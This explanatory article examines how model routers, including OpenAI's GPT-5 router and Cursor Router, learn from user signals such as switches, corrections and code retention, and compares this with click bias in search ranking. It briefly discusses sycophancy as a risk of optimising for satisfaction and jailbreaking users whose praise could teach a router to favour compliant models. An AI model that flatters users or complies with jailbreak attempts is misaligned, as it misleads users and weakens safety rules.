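# What model routers learn from user behaviour, and the biases that come with it

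## What is a model router, and what is it trained on?

A model router is the component of an AI product that selects which model answers each request, or how much reasoning is used to answer it. Several language models may operate behind what looks to the user like a single assistant, and they differ in price, speed and ability. The most important distinction here is between fast models, which start answering at once, and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps first and are slower and more expensive.

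Some routers follow hand-written rules, and others learn from examples. A company with many users can easily collect examples by recording when they switch to another model, prefer one answer to another, correct the assistant, or move on. A router that learns from this behaviour may learn which model answers best, but it may also learn which model people find quickest or most agreeable, and that can lead it to send the same request to a different model.

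The idea of routing predates August 2025, when it became widely known because OpenAI released GPT-5 and put a router at the centre of ChatGPT. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that systems built from an ensemble of models go back to around 2018, and that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that the earlier GPT-4 contained a router.

### Why products route

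The most obvious reason to use a router is money. At its launch, GPT-5 cost developers $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while the smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, cost 40 cents, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 2026) describes the dilemma this creates for software developers. Those who send everything to the most capable model pay top prices for simple requests, which often make up much of their traffic, while those who settle on a cheaper model lose quality on the hard requests. Agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, make the problem worse because one task can involve dozens of calls to a model, many of them routine. Microsoft sells a router and so has an interest in this argument, but the 25-fold difference in price gives it some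 support.

Extra reasoning also helps with some tasks more than others. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey, cites findings that step-by-step reasoning mainly improves answers in mathematics and logic, with limited gains elsewhere. Models tend to "overthink" simple queries and "underthink" complex ones.

Users are not well placed to choose a model themselves. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's menu included GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, and a newcomer could not tell from the names that o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not. Anyone who ignored the menu got the default model for every question, easy or hard. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* distinguishes novices, for whom automatic choice simplifies things, from experts, who may choose better than the router and may resent losing the choice.

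### One request, from features to decision

Microsoft's router works in two steps. Suppose a developer's program sends it a photograph of a circuit diagram and a question about why the circuit fails. The router first discards every model that cannot accept images, use the tools the request calls for, or return the required output format. It then ranks the remaining models. It uses the request, the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far to estimate how well each model would answer. It weighs those estimates against price according to a mode the developer has set in advance (quality, cost, or a balance of the two).

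Routers differ in how they arrive at the estimate. Moslem and Kelleher's survey covers simple threshold rules, which need no training, classifiers trained on records of past performance, and bandit algorithms, which keep adjusting their choices as results come in. One system they describe, IRT-Router, borrows from the theory of school testing. It assigns each model an ability and each query a difficulty, uses these to compute the probability of a correct answer, and picks the model with the best score after combining that probability with the model's cost. A related design, the cascade, has a small model answer first and passes the query to a larger one only if the answer looks inadequate. A router in the strict sense chooses before any model has answered, so it must predict the quality of the answer.

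The usual objective fits on one line:

U(x, m) = q(x, m) − λ · c(x, m)

Here x is the request, m is one of the available models, and q(x, m) is the quality of m's answer to x, for instance the probability that it is correct. The cost of that answer, c(x, m), can be measured in money, waiting time, or a mixture of the two. The Greek letter λ (lambda) is how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. The router picks the model with the highest utility, U. When λ is zero, cost has no effect and the router always picks the model with the highest quality q(x, m). As λ grows, it sends more requests to the lowest-cost model.

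With only a fast model F and a reasoning model R to choose from, the rule becomes: use R when

q(x, R) − q(x, F) > λ · [c(x, R) − c(x, F)]

In an invented example, the fast model costs 1 unit, the reasoning model costs 10, and λ is 0.02. The router then picks the reasoning model only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.18. On a question about a capital city, the chances are 0.98 for the fast model and 0.99 for the reasoning model, so the router picks the fast model. On a tricky algebra problem they are 0.40 and 0.85, so it picks the reasoning model. On a problem that both models will probably get wrong, with chances of 0.05 and 0.08, it picks the fast model, even though this is the hardest of the three. The choice depends on the gain from using the stronger model, and difficulty is only a rough guide to that gain. RouteLMT, a machine translation router in Moslem and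 Kelleher's survey, uses the gain directly as its signal.

An operator can read costs off a bill, but nobody observes quality, q, so the operator has to use something it can record as the training target instead. Users can supply much of this data.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the GPT-5 router

OpenAI briefly described its router in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the launch post of 7 August, and used almost the same words in the system card, the safety document released with the model. A fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking handled the harder ones, and the router chose between them in real time. It based the choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and the user's stated intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in the prompt. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of the models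 handled further requests.

The router has those inputs when it chooses a model, but the training signals arrive afterwards. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on "real signals", such as when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. It introduced the list with "including", so there may have been others.

The public knows little else about the router. OpenAI never disclosed how much weight each signal carried, what class of model the router was, or whether anything corrected the signals for bias. It also did not define the signals. A preference rate might come from thumbs-up buttons or side-by-side comparisons, and measured correctness might be judged by an answer key, a test suite or a second model. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture, training methods and data among the details OpenAI did not disclose. Any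 account of what this router learned from its users is therefore an inference from one sentence and from evidence about comparable systems.

The value of λ was also missing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes user complaints that the routing was opaque and unreliable, and a suspicion that OpenAI was steering expensive requests towards cheaper models. The router had malfunctioned at launch, but users could not distinguish a broken router from a poor estimate of quality or a high λ, because they would see a weak answer from a fast model in each case. OpenAI responded in the same month by adding manual Fast and Thinking modes beside the automatic one and restoring GPT-4o for paying users.

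OpenAI also used the router for purposes the formula doesn't cover. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the router sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending them to the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead. OpenAI said that after an update, GPT-5 Instant handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

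### Where routing stands in December 2026

ChatGPT's consumer plans no longer switch between models based on how complex a question is. Free users and those on the cheapest subscription lost the router in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. In its *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September 2026, OpenAI announced the end of automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for the Plus and Pro plans worldwide. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety reasons.

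Workplace accounts follow different rules. The table combines OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, with the companion pages for organisations, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| ChatGPT plan | Automatic switching by complexity | How a user gets more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | No | Selects "Think" |
| Plus, Pro | No | Picks a thinking level |
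| Business | Yes, while Instant is selected; adjustable under "Higher intelligence" | Picks a level, or leaves it to ChatGPT |
| Enterprise, Edu | Only in workspaces configured for specialised medical routing | Picks a thinking level |

In 2025 OpenAI said it planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into one. In GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, powers every level from Instant to Extra High, and the levels differ in how much the model thinks. Setting this amount automatically involves the same trade-off as picking between two models, so the definition of a router covers components that do either.

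The GPT-5 router is largely gone from ChatGPT, but more products now use routers and face the same design problem. Microsoft's router chooses among more than 40 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and others, and developers can call it by writing "auto" in place of a model name. It works with coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The code editor Cursor has its own router.

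### What the logs contain

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user means to give, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is behaviour treated as a judgement, though the user did not intend it as one, such as switching models, copying an answer or moving on. Of OpenAI's three signals, model switches are implicit, and preference rates are probably explicit, at least in part. Measured correctness is a correctness proxy, an automatic score used to estimate whether an answer is right, and need not involve the user.

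Implicit feedback is attractive because users provide it without any extra effort, and it also influences decisions made outside routers. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Its release notes gave the reason that "we observed users prefer faster responses". Staff made this change, and the notes do not attribute it to a router. But in both cases user behaviour is used to set how much a model reasons, and a preference for speed does not show whether the faster answers were right.

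Whatever the signal, the log provides only partial feedback, meaning that it shows the outcome only for the model that was used. If the fast model answered a question, the log contains the user's reaction to that answer and nothing about the answer the reasoning model would have given. Which outcomes appear depends on the logging policy, the rule that chose the model for each request during data collection. In a product that already has a router, the logging policy is usually that router, perhaps in an earlier version. If it sent all legal questions to the fast model, the data used to train its successor contains no evidence of how the reasoning model handles them.

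A company can collect the missing outcomes by running every model on every query, but Moslem and Kelleher note that such data is expensive to collect and to keep up to date as new models appear. Users supply a little of it when they rerun a question on another model, which produces two outcomes for one request. However, these users are unlikely to be typical, and they mostly rerun questions when they dislike the first answer.

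### Unfair sampling and the wrong target

Two separate things can go wrong when a router learns from a log like this. Let Y be the recorded signal, for example 1 if the user stayed with the answer and 0 if the user switched. Let O = 1 mean that the outcome made it into the log, and let E stand for an average. A router trained on the log estimates E[Y | x, m, O = 1], the average signal for request x and model m among the logged cases. What its operator wants is q(x, m). The gap between them splits in two:

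E[Y | x, m, O = 1] − q(x, m) = {E[Y | x, m, O = 1] − E[Y | x, m]} + {E[Y | x, m] − q(x, m)}

The first bracket is the error from unfair sampling, which arises when the logged cases differ from the rest. GPT-5's launch may be an example. Only paying users could choose a model from a menu, so any switches made through it came from them. If paying users are more patient with slow answers than free users, their switches will make the reasoning model look more popular than it is among all users. Statistical correction can often fix this error by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to enter the log, but it fails for cases that had no chance of entering it.

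The second bracket is the error from a wrong target, and fair sampling doesn't reduce it. Even if every user rated every model's answer to every question, the router would still be estimating what users like, though it would do so very well. The obvious danger is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when correcting them would be more accurate or better for them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5* that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction, in which case the improvement would show up as a lower satisfaction score.

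A router chooses between models by comparing their scores, so a bias that raises every model's score on a request by the same amount doesn't change its choice. A bias does harm when it differs between models, because one flatters users more or answers faster than another.

Either error can cause misallocation, where the stronger model gets requests that gain little from it while requests that would gain more go to a weaker model. In the invented example above, the capital city question would go to the reasoning model and the algebra question to the fast one. The fast model may keep the algebra because the log contains no reasoning-model answers to algebra questions, or because users reward answers that arrive immediately and read well.

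Researchers have begun to treat the two errors separately. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues (2025) that trains a router on logs in which only the deployed model answered each query, and corrects for how those models were chosen. They also describe Meta-Router, which starts with plentiful but biased preference comparisons and corrects them using a small set of gold-standard labels that must come from a source other than the preference data.

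## What does each signal record?

A log records what a user did, and the operator has to infer why. Suppose a user reads an answer and then switches to another model. The answer may have been wrong, or right but slow, and the log entry is the same in both cases. The table lists six such events, the obvious way to read each as a judgement on the answer, and other possible reasons for it.

| Event in the log | Obvious reading | Other reasons for the same event |
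|---|---|---|
| Switching models | The answer was bad | It was slow or expensive; the user disliked the tone, reached a usage limit, began a different task or was curious |
| Asking for another answer | The answer was bad | The user wanted several versions, or was checking whether the model would repeat itself |
| Choosing one of two answers | The chosen answer was better | It was longer, better laid out or more flattering; the user clicked at random to get on |
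| Correcting the assistant | The answer was wrong | The request was vague, or the user had a change of mind |
| Moving on | The answer was right | The user missed the fault, gave up, or repaired it without comment |
| Keeping the code | The code was good | Nobody reviewed it, or nobody has touched the project since |

The harm from the reasons in the last column depends on how common they are and whether they affect one model more than another. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where software agents leave detailed records of their work.

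### Switching models

The code editor Cursor offers models from several companies in one menu. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* profiles Nate Schmidt, a Cursor engineer who studies what makes developers "quietly switch away" from a model mid-task. His team noticed that scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) no longer matched how developers received the models. Cursor concluded that the benchmarks were too tidy and built its own. But developers may also have been reacting to things other than the quality of the models' work.

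Some users avoid a router for reasons unrelated to its answers. After Cursor launched one in July 2026, a user on its forum who was used to a cheap flat rate for automatic model choice found that the new default billed at the price of whichever model the router picked. Another refused to use the new modes without control over which models the router could select. A handful of forum posts can't show how common these reasons are, but a log would record each of these users as someone who turned the router down.

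Switching also has drawbacks, so some dissatisfied users stay with the same model. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that a model reuses stored computation from earlier in a conversation. A different model can't use that store, so the first reply after a switch is slower and more expensive. The new model also has to continue a conversation that another model wrote, possibly using tools the new model doesn't have. If its first reply is poor, the switch itself may be the cause.

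About 60% of developers on Cursor pick one model for everything and rarely switch. According to Cursor's documentation, administrators can also lock the menu to automatic routing, and then nobody on the team can switch, however bad the answers are. Cursor hides the name of the chosen model by default so that users judge the result and not the brand. This removes one irrelevant reason for rejecting an answer, but users can still reject it over speed, price or tone.

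### Asking for another answer

A "regenerate" button usually draws a second answer from the same model. Language models generate text partly at random, so the second answer can differ a lot from the first. If the user keeps it, the log records a comparison between two answers from one model, which does little to show whether a different model would have done better. The reason for the press is also ambiguous. The user may have disliked the first answer, but someone looking for a company name may press the button ten times because the suggestions are useful.

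### Choosing between two answers

A side-by-side choice is a cleaner signal, because the user compares two answers to the same request. But the answer the user prefers may not be the correct one, since a user who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether behaviour could reveal these choices without anyone having to ask. In the study, 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, asked language models 1,336 questions about Wikipedia topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well. In 695 cases, they saw answers from two different models side by side and stated which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

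The researchers then trained reward models, which predict the answer a person will prefer. Reward models that read only the text were right about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Chang and colleagues suggest this was because the answers rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. A reward model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Reading time and the furthest point reached in the text were informative, since people tend to finish answers they like. The mouse data contributed more than the gaze data. Accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. Readers have to scroll through long answers, so their mouse movements follow their gaze on those answers.

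The 64% figure is probably too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the cases they later used to test the reward model. The same method without that selection reached 61%. Just 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the training data probably reflected most test users' habits. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer before continuing, which ordinary users don't do.

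More accurate predictions did not consistently produce better models either. The team used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results out of ten. Text-only predictions improved the average score by 0.12 points, and mouse data without gaze data improved it by 0.35. Combining mouse and gaze data, which had predicted preferences most accurately, improved it by only 0.19. Mouse tracking would give a router a cheap source of preference labels, but those labels would measure correctness no better than the preferences themselves.

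### Correcting the assistant

Users' follow-up messages look more informative, because they often include a reason. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied these messages in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that people visit to compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They counted four kinds as negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer lacked.

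By this definition, most follow-up messages contained feedback. In WildChat it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages. Praise was rare in both datasets. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot. This request counts against the first answer even if the user had never mentioned labels. Because feedback follows most answers, its presence does little to separate good answers from bad ones.

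Operators with millions of conversations have to label feedback automatically, which adds errors. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On full conversations, it distinguished positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback with 55% accuracy, and it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, has the same difficulty. In sessions with one agent, Claude Code, users interrupted or pushed back on 50% of prompts. The "correction" label covers users who supply missing information and users who change the requirements halfway through, for example by deciding they don't want tests after all. A router that counted all of these as failures would penalise the model when users changed their plans. A language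 model assigned the labels, matching human judgement 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind it was.

Pushback also depends on the work and the person. It reached 74% in user interface work, where mistakes such as a misplaced button are easy to see. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the least fluent users of AI did not visibly complain after 85.6% of failures, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent.

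Liu and colleagues then tested whether training on follow-ups could improve two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, and the results were mixed. The simplest method pushed a model towards answers users had praised and away from answers they had criticised. On WildBench, a benchmark of long and complex requests, this lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral's score barely changed with LMSYS data but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat data.

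A more elaborate method used the content of the complaint. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer to address the user's objection, and the small models were trained on the rewrites. With WildChat data, this gave both models their best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, a harder benchmark, it left Vicuna at 23.4, lower than before training. Vicuna reached 28.7 when it was trained instead on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen messages, with no feedback.

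These were small, old models learning to write answers, and a router has the easier job of comparing models. It can average over thousands of conversations, so random misreadings largely cancel out. Misreadings of praise can consistently favour one model, and those don't cancel. The LMSYS requests that drew praise were of the lowest average quality. Many came from users trying to "jailbreak" a model (get it past its safety rules), who praised it to encourage it to go further. LiteLLM's *Adaptive Router* documentation describes a router that keeps learning from conversations. Messages such as "thanks!" count as satisfaction and change its later routing. With users like those in LMSYS, such a router could learn to send harmful requests to the model most willing to comply.

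### Moving on

Neither a complaint nor its absence reliably shows whether a response succeeded. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it marked 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed.

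Some of the invisible failures would look like successes in a log. In what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that nobody points it out. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation.

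Most of the conversations behind the 79% figure had only one user message, so those users never wrote anything after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Someone who leaves after one answer may have got what they came for. AI models assigned the labels, without people checking each answer. When newer models answered 2,000 of the old prompts, failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining ones still counted as invisible. But no user saw those new answers, so that part of the study can't show how people would have reacted.

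Programming is probably a favourable case. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often have the expertise to recognise a mistake. Moving on to the next feature is also better evidence of success than leaving, because the user stays and builds on the result.

### Keeping the code

Code offers a slower signal that doesn't depend on what the user says. Heule and Katz define Cursor's "keep rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The rate falls if users have to rewrite the code or ask the agent to fix it.

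Whether users keep an agent's code also depends on how closely they check it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and 56% where the human and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan favours less scrutiny, since commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, against 0.15 for commits with code from both.

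Over longer periods, results also depend on how changes are counted. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and ran 88 versions of the analysis. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, 15 of 22 versions found that its code was modified sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Lines in the same project tend to change together, and once the analysis allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, no more than chance would produce. For agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, code lasted longer than human code whichever method was used, though the size of the difference varied. A company that compares models by keep rate has to make the same choices about counting, since one large rewrite can remove thousands of lines at once. Developers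 also change code that works. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most common reason for modifying AI-generated files was to extend a feature.

### How Cursor Router uses these signals

Cursor Router, launched on 22 July 2026 for teams and large organisations, is the best documented router trained on user behaviour. Cursor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture, so the router's details may have changed since the summer.

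Cursor trained the first version on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the training target. A language model classifies whether the agent succeeded based on the user's next message. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong positive, and correcting the agent counts as a strong negative. Pasting in a stack trace, the report a program produces when it crashes, counts as a failure.

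O'Keefe and Volkov described the system in more detail in August, in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. Their dataset covers a range of models and contains hundreds of thousands of turns, each made up of a user's message and the agent's response. Every turn has a satisfaction label and a cost, which includes the extra expense of switching models mid-conversation. They don't say whether Cursor assigned the models at random or users chose them, which affects how fairly the models can be compared.

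For each new turn, the router makes up to two decisions. A predictor called Compass first estimates how likely the user is to be satisfied. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the turn goes to Grok, the inexpensive model. Raising the threshold sends more turns to the expensive models.

If the estimate is too low, the router chooses among the expensive models. It classifies the turn by domain (such as database schemas), by task (such as fixing bugs), and by modifiers that can apply to any domain or task, such as whether the change is mainly visual. Cursor compared the models' satisfaction records in each category. OpenAI's Sol did well at planning and understanding existing code, Anthropic's Opus at running and optimising systems, and Anthropic's Fable at debugging and visual work. A model is eligible for a category only if Cursor is about 75% confident that it improves on the inexpensive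 model there. An optimiser then chooses the mix of eligible models that gives the largest expected gain while keeping the average cost per turn within a budget. A smaller budget has the same effect as a higher λ, the weight that the operator gives to cost.

### What Compass predicts

O'Keefe and Volkov treat predicted satisfaction as a stand-in for complexity. They reason that users rarely correct simple tasks, such as making a commit, and correct complex work more often. In live use, 96% of the turns that Compass rated most likely to succeed received a positive signal, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely to succeed. Compass's ratings therefore help predict which turns are more likely to draw complaints. Those may not be the turns on which the agent makes the most mistakes, because users may not notice some mistakes.

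Let e be the probability that the agent's work contains a fault, d the probability that the user notices a fault and objects, and f the probability that the user sends a correction although the work was sound. Then

P(positive signal) = 1 − [e · d + (1 − e) · f]

In one invented task, an agent changes a page layout. It gets the change wrong 10% of the time, users notice 95% of the faults, and they change their minds about 20% of the correct results. The probability of a positive signal is 1 − (0.095 + 0.18), or about 73%. In a second invented task, the agent changes the code that checks users' permissions. It gets the change wrong 30% of the time, but users notice only 10% of the faults and change their minds about only 2% of the correct results. The probability of a positive signal is 1 − (0.03 + 0.014), or about 96%. Compass would keep the permissions code on the inexpensive model and send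 the layout to a better one, even though the agent gets the permissions code wrong three times as often.

These results are close to the real 71% and 96%, so Cursor's figures neither rule out this kind of mistake nor show that it happens. Developers do run their code, and many faults produce errors they can't overlook. Compass is most likely to go wrong on faults that take weeks to appear, such as security holes, and with users who don't check their code.

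Compass also gives each turn a single score, regardless of which model might handle it. The score measures the turn's difficulty, not how much a stronger model would improve the response. The comparison by category partly corrects for this, because a turn moves to an expensive model only in categories where users have reacted better to that model. But the comparison uses the same satisfaction signal, so if users miss a fault whether Grok or Fable made it, the comparison won't reflect that Fable makes it less often.

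### The 75% threshold

The confidence threshold is a source of error even if satisfaction is a perfect measure of quality. If an expensive model is exactly as good as the inexpensive one in some category, random variation will still make it look better, and in a one-sided test at 75% confidence it will pass 25% of the time. With three such models and independent tests, the probability that at least one passes is

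1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

So if the tests were independent, the router would be more likely than not to find an apparent improvement in a category where none of the three models offers one. They are not fully independent, because all three models are compared with the same results from the inexpensive model. This lowers the probability to about 46%, assuming each model has the same amount of data and the usual bell-curve approximation holds. More data would make the false gains smaller but not less frequent. The optimiser adds to the problem by looking for the largest gains, which tend to be the ones that chance has exaggerated most.

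A false pass wastes money but doesn't make the answers worse, because the model is still as good as Grok. A stricter threshold, such as the 95% common in science, would reject many models that are better than Grok. Cursor also tunes the thresholds and budgets on one part of its data and tests the finished policy on another, which should reveal whether the policy's gains are mostly luck. But this checks only the policy as a whole, so the policy could still send work in some categories to an expensive model for no benefit.

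### What the live tests measured

Cursor then ran A/B tests of the router on millions of user requests. An A/B test runs two or more versions side by side and compares the results. At launch, the router's most capable mode came close to Fable on user satisfaction and cost about 60% less. By August, O'Keefe and Volkov reported satisfaction above Fable's at 68% lower cost. A/B tests capture effects that offline estimates miss, such as the cost of switching models mid-conversation. With proper random assignment, they also avoid unfair sampling, because similar users and requests reach every version.

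They don't deal with a wrong target, because the test scores the router on the same kind of user reaction that trained it. If the router had learned to send work to whichever model makes the least noticeable mistakes, its satisfaction score would go up. Cursor's other measure of quality, the keep rate, offers some protection, since a fault that nobody notices today may force a rewrite next month. At launch Cursor reported no drop in the keep rate compared with using a single frontier model. But in the short term both measures miss the same faults, because a developer who doesn't notice a fault will move on and keep the code.

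## What did search engines learn about bias in clicks?

Search engines have learned from user behaviour for much longer than model routers. A search engine logs which results people click, and its ranker, which orders the results, can train on those clicks instead of ratings from paid experts. But whether someone clicks a result depends on its position on the page as well as its content. Researchers have spent about twenty years measuring the effect of position and trying to remove it.

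### Clicks are not judgements

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to find out what people look at before they click. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to complete ten search tasks with Google, such as finding the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and got usable eye data from 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but they clicked the first far more. They looked much less at results below the sixth or so, which usually required scrolling.

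Google may have put the better result first. To check this, the researchers recruited another 22 students and altered the results pages without telling them. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list reversed. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked. The table shows the number of searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

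| Order shown | Better result, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students chose the better result almost every time when it was in first place, but less than half the time when it was in second. If they had clicked on merit alone, they would have chosen it about as often in either position. In a fuller account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) calculated a p-value of 0.003 for each of the two orders, which means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The test treats the clicks as independent, although each student contributed several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than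 the p-value suggests. The 2005 paper concluded that users trust the search engine to put the best result first. The 2007 paper treats the influence of position as established, but trust only as a likely explanation.

The content of the results still affected clicks. When the list was in reverse order, the students clicked further down the page, with the average rank of a clicked result moving from 2.66 to 4.03, and they made fewer clicks per search, 0.64 instead of 0.80. They also chose worse results. On the judges' ranking, where 1 is the best, the average clicked result went from 2.10 to 2.45. A click therefore means that a result looked good compared with its neighbours, and on a poor page that result may not be very good.

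Comparisons between results were more reliable than single clicks. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. However, this rule can only find preferences for a lower result over a higher one. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a ranker trained on such preferences tends to reverse the order of the list. They proposed correcting for position directly, which requires a model of how people click.

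### Two models of a click

The simplest such model, the position-based model, multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(relevant)

The model multiplies the probability that a user examines a result, meaning looks at it and considers it, by the probability that the user clicks it after examining it. The first probability depends only on the result's rank, and the second only on the search and the result. The model captures position bias, the tendency to click prominently placed results whatever their quality. Click logs are hard to interpret because they reflect only the product of the two probabilities. A result with few clicks may be irrelevant, or it may be excellent but ranked too low for most people to see.

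The cascade model makes a different assumption. Users read from the top, click the first result that seems worthwhile, and leave. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the probabilities that the results at ranks 1, 2 and so on are relevant, then

P(click at rank k) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ₋₁) × rₖ

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell et al., 2008) tested four explanations of position bias by changing the order of results on a major search engine. Simple position models, including one in which attention fades steadily down the page, fitted the clicks poorly. The cascade model best explained the bias in the top few ranks.

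In the cascade model, whether users reach the second result depends on how relevant the first one is. If the first result is relevant to 30% of users, 70% go on to the second, but if it is relevant to 90%, only 10% do. The share of users who examine the second result therefore varies between searches, and a correction that assumes a fixed share will be wrong for many of them. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) demonstrates this with simulated clicks. With the same searches and the same number of clicks, a ranker corrected with the position-based model did significantly worse when the simulated users followed a variant of the cascade model than when they followed the position-based model.

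The basic cascade model allows only one click per search, but a few of the Cornell students clicked both of the top two results. Much of the later work on correcting for click bias has used the position-based model because it is simple.

### Inverse propensity weighting

In search, a result's propensity is the probability that the user examined it at the position where it appeared. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click's weight by that probability, so a click on a result that few people see counts for more.

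Suppose result A is relevant to 30% of people who make a certain search and is at rank 1, which everyone examines. Result B is relevant to 60% of them but is at rank 4, which they examine 25% of the time. In 1,000 searches, A gets 1,000 × 1 × 0.3 = 300 clicks and B gets 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 150. A ranker that counts clicks would score A twice as high as B. Weighting divides each result's clicks by the examination rate at its rank, which gives 300 / 1 = 300 for A and 150 / 0.25 = 600 for B. These are the numbers of searches in which each result was relevant.

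This works in general, and the proof is short. For one result in one search, let r be 1 if the result is relevant to the user and 0 if it isn't. Let o be 1 if the user examines it and 0 otherwise, and let p be the propensity, the probability that o is 1. Assume for now that users click a result exactly when they examine it and it is relevant, so the click c equals o × r. The weighted click is c / p. Its average over the chance that the user looks is

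E[c / p] = E[o × r / p] = (r / p) × E[o] = (r / p) × p = r

The second step takes r and p outside the average because they don't depend on whether this user looks. The third replaces the average of o with p, because o is 1 with probability p. The two propensities then cancel and leave the relevance. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average but may be wrong in any particular sample. The proof requires p to be above zero, because a result that nobody ever saw has no clicks to weight.

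Joachims and colleagues applied this to whole rankings. They scored a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so lower is better. To estimate a new ranking's score from old clicks, they divided each clicked result's rank in the new ranking by its propensity in the old one, then added up these values. The total is right on average if each term is, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A company can therefore use clicks from one ranker to evaluate another that no user has seen, which makes this weighting attractive for choosing between models too.

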